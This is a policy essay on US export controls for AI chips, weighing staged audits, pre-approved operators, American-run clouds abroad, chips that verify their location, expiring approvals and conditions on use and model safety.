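Delivering chips first weakens the supplier's position, because the buyer can then refuse an audit and keep running them. The supplier still has some leverage over a buyer that will need parts, updates and newer chips, so IFP goes too far when it argues that direct sales give up "both visibility and control the moment hardware crosses borders". G42, for example, has kept making concessions largely because it wants many more chips than it has received. But a ministry that wants one small cluster for ten years may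 not care about the next order, and a smuggler certainly doesn't. Splitting a large order into batches, with an audit before each one, keeps more leverage than shipping it all at once.

### Approving operators in advance

BIS could examine operators before they have an urgent order, as in the validated end user programme. The slow review would then happen once, often while the data centre is still under construction, and officials would have more time for unfamiliar buyers.

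The operator pays for guards, assessors and record-keeping before it knows whether BIS will approve it, and Microsoft can afford this more easily than a Malaysian start-up can. IFP suggests that Commerce publish baseline measures for large exports of computing power, covering customer checks, cybersecurity and smuggling. An operator could then prepare while it waited for approval, and would be less exposed to later changes in the rules.

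A company can also change owners or take on a Chinese customer the week after it is approved, so BIS needs the power and the staff to review it again. The current exemptions, for named recipients in the UAE and for American-owned ones under the November rule, guard even less well against such changes. Nationality is quick to check but is a poor guide to whether a data centre is secure.

### American clouds in the partner country

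IFP would rather American companies sold computing power than chips to countries that are not close US allies. The companies would own and run the machines, in the partner country or elsewhere. They could often provide computing power immediately from existing data centres, whereas building a new one "can take years". They could also check customers, keep records and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

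This is probably the strongest safeguard available today, since it keeps chips under US control after delivery without any new technology. It would also build on existing powers. Richardson and colleagues point out that Washington can regulate chips already installed abroad through the American companies that operate them, which is difficult with ordinary export controls.

The drawback for the partner country is that it becomes dependent on American cloud services. IFP lists "long-term dependence on American infrastructure" among the advantages of these services, but warns in the same paper that most countries want American technology without American dependency. An American operator will not reassure a government worried about sanctions or the Cloud Act, wherever the data centre is.

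IFP proposes confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted even while processing it, so that the operator cannot read it. This does not protect customers from being cut off. It also makes misuse harder to detect, because the encryption that protects a hospital's scans would also hide a police force's face searches from the operator. An American operator may also not examine a well-paying customer closely, as the case of Microsoft and the Israeli military unit suggests.

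### Chips that report their location

A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply comes back within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A server in Singapore could confirm that a chip was in or near Johor and not in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow connection can only make the chip look farther away than it is. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and have another machine answer for it.

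The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. The bill would accept location messages, site inspections or statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, makes the good practical objection that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, and an operator that knows the date can hide problems beforehand.

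By 4 December 2026, the congressional leaders involved had agreed to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The final text was not yet public, and the act had not become law.

In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia has not confirmed this. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on Nvidia's H100.

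Nvidia has since weakened the industry's case. On 30 November 2026, a day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in Congress, it said that non-American companies renting out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that shows where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips and supplies records for BIS audits. Washington agreed to let Qatar import three times that number of chips. The requirement applies to cloud companies, so it would not cover a ministry that bought servers for its own use.

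Huang told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). He added in his written testimony that no company could stop the smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

Location data would help most against smuggling and very little against remote rental, because a chip in Johor correctly reports that it is in Johor even when a Chinese company is using it remotely. Even a smuggled chip may stop reporting its location, and then someone has to go and look for it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS's resources as extremely constrained, so many of these cases could go uninvestigated.

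Three companies that develop chip-tracking technology told Congress that tracking would speed up licence approvals and increase sales, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, citing NBC. The companies would profit from the bill, but their reasoning is sound if BIS shortens its reviews in return. An official who can check where chips are after export has less need to settle every doubt before approving a licence. If BIS did not shorten its reviews, exporters would face an extra requirement without getting licences any faster.

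### Approvals that expire

Washington could also approve a buyer quickly for a short period and renew the approval if audits go well. A first approval might cover 10,000 chips for a year, with a larger batch to follow. Officials would risk less on each decision, and the buyer would have a reason to keep following the conditions after delivery, when Washington's other leverage is weakest.

One-year approvals make financing difficult because few banks will lend for 15 years against them. G42's expiring approval has already made its campus harder to fund. Each renewal also goes back to the office that was slow to grant the first approval. G42 is also a poor model because its renewal depends on American ownership as well as its record.

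Both problems would shrink if expiry stopped new deliveries but didn't affect installed chips, and if approval continued automatically unless BIS objected in writing by a fixed date. The United States would lose some leverage, but banks could finance the project. BIS, rather than the project, would also bear the consequences of BIS's delays.

### What partner countries object to, and what they might accept

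All four proposals let the US government keep some control over machines in other countries. IFP expects countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria to hedge between the US and China, and warns that they may see American attempts to build lasting ties as coercive. Location tracking is easy to criticise. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip, citing American proposals for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but a defence ministry in Cairo or Jakarta might still dislike its data centre reporting to a foreign company whose records go to the US government.

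The draft act is meant to address part of this worry. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, it would bar features that weaken a chip's cybersecurity or switch the chip off without due process, and would leave performance limits to a later study. But the law could change after the buyer has installed the chips.

Buyers might object less if they also received the information. A register open to both the American and Malaysian governments would fill the gaps in Malaysia's records and give it a way to dispute American accusations. If shared security standards led other buyers and the host's regulator to accept the same audit, the operator would pay for one audit instead of three.

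Assured supply would be worth more. A buyer that met the agreed standards could receive a fixed number of chips each year and a promise that Washington would not cut off installed machines except for listed breaches. If this added 20 points to the value of the American deal in the earlier bargaining example with a strong Chinese offer and no delay, the strictest terms the buyer would accept would rise from 3 to 5. But the buyer has to believe the promise, and BIS can currently revoke a licence without notice. A formal agreement between governments would be more convincing than a press release, but it would limit Washington's freedom to change the rules.

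### Adding use and safety conditions

The same system could be used to apply conditions on use. Richardson and colleagues cite earlier proposals for cloud operators to keep records, verify AI companies' promises about how they use computing power, and enforce regulations. The Diffusion Rule's human rights clause also relied on operators. Either approach could start with the billing records operators already keep.

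Some uses are much easier to identify from those records than others. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against customers trying to hide their activity. A search for a missing child and a search for a dissident may look the same in such data. To tell them apart, someone would need access to the police force's own logs and the independence to complain about what they contained, which depend more on courts and contracts than on chips.

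Meters built into chips to count their calculations could eventually help show whether a developer had trained a very large model without reporting it. Ansari cites estimates that the meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, they would be in wide use by late 2031 at the earliest and perhaps not until 2034.

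IFP comes closest to a concrete proposal on safety. It wants some American packages to include equipment and software that partner countries can use to evaluate AI models themselves. These tools would be developed in consultation with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's model-testing body. IFP presents them as a way to build trust in American models and check that they meet local rules. The proposal would not require anyone to test for dangerous capabilities, but governments with the tools could add such tests.

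A safety condition of this kind need not delay delivery of the chips, because the danger lies in the model. An operator could install the chips first, then test a powerful model before offering it to customers. The wait for a licence is therefore a weak reason to leave safety conditions out of these deals.
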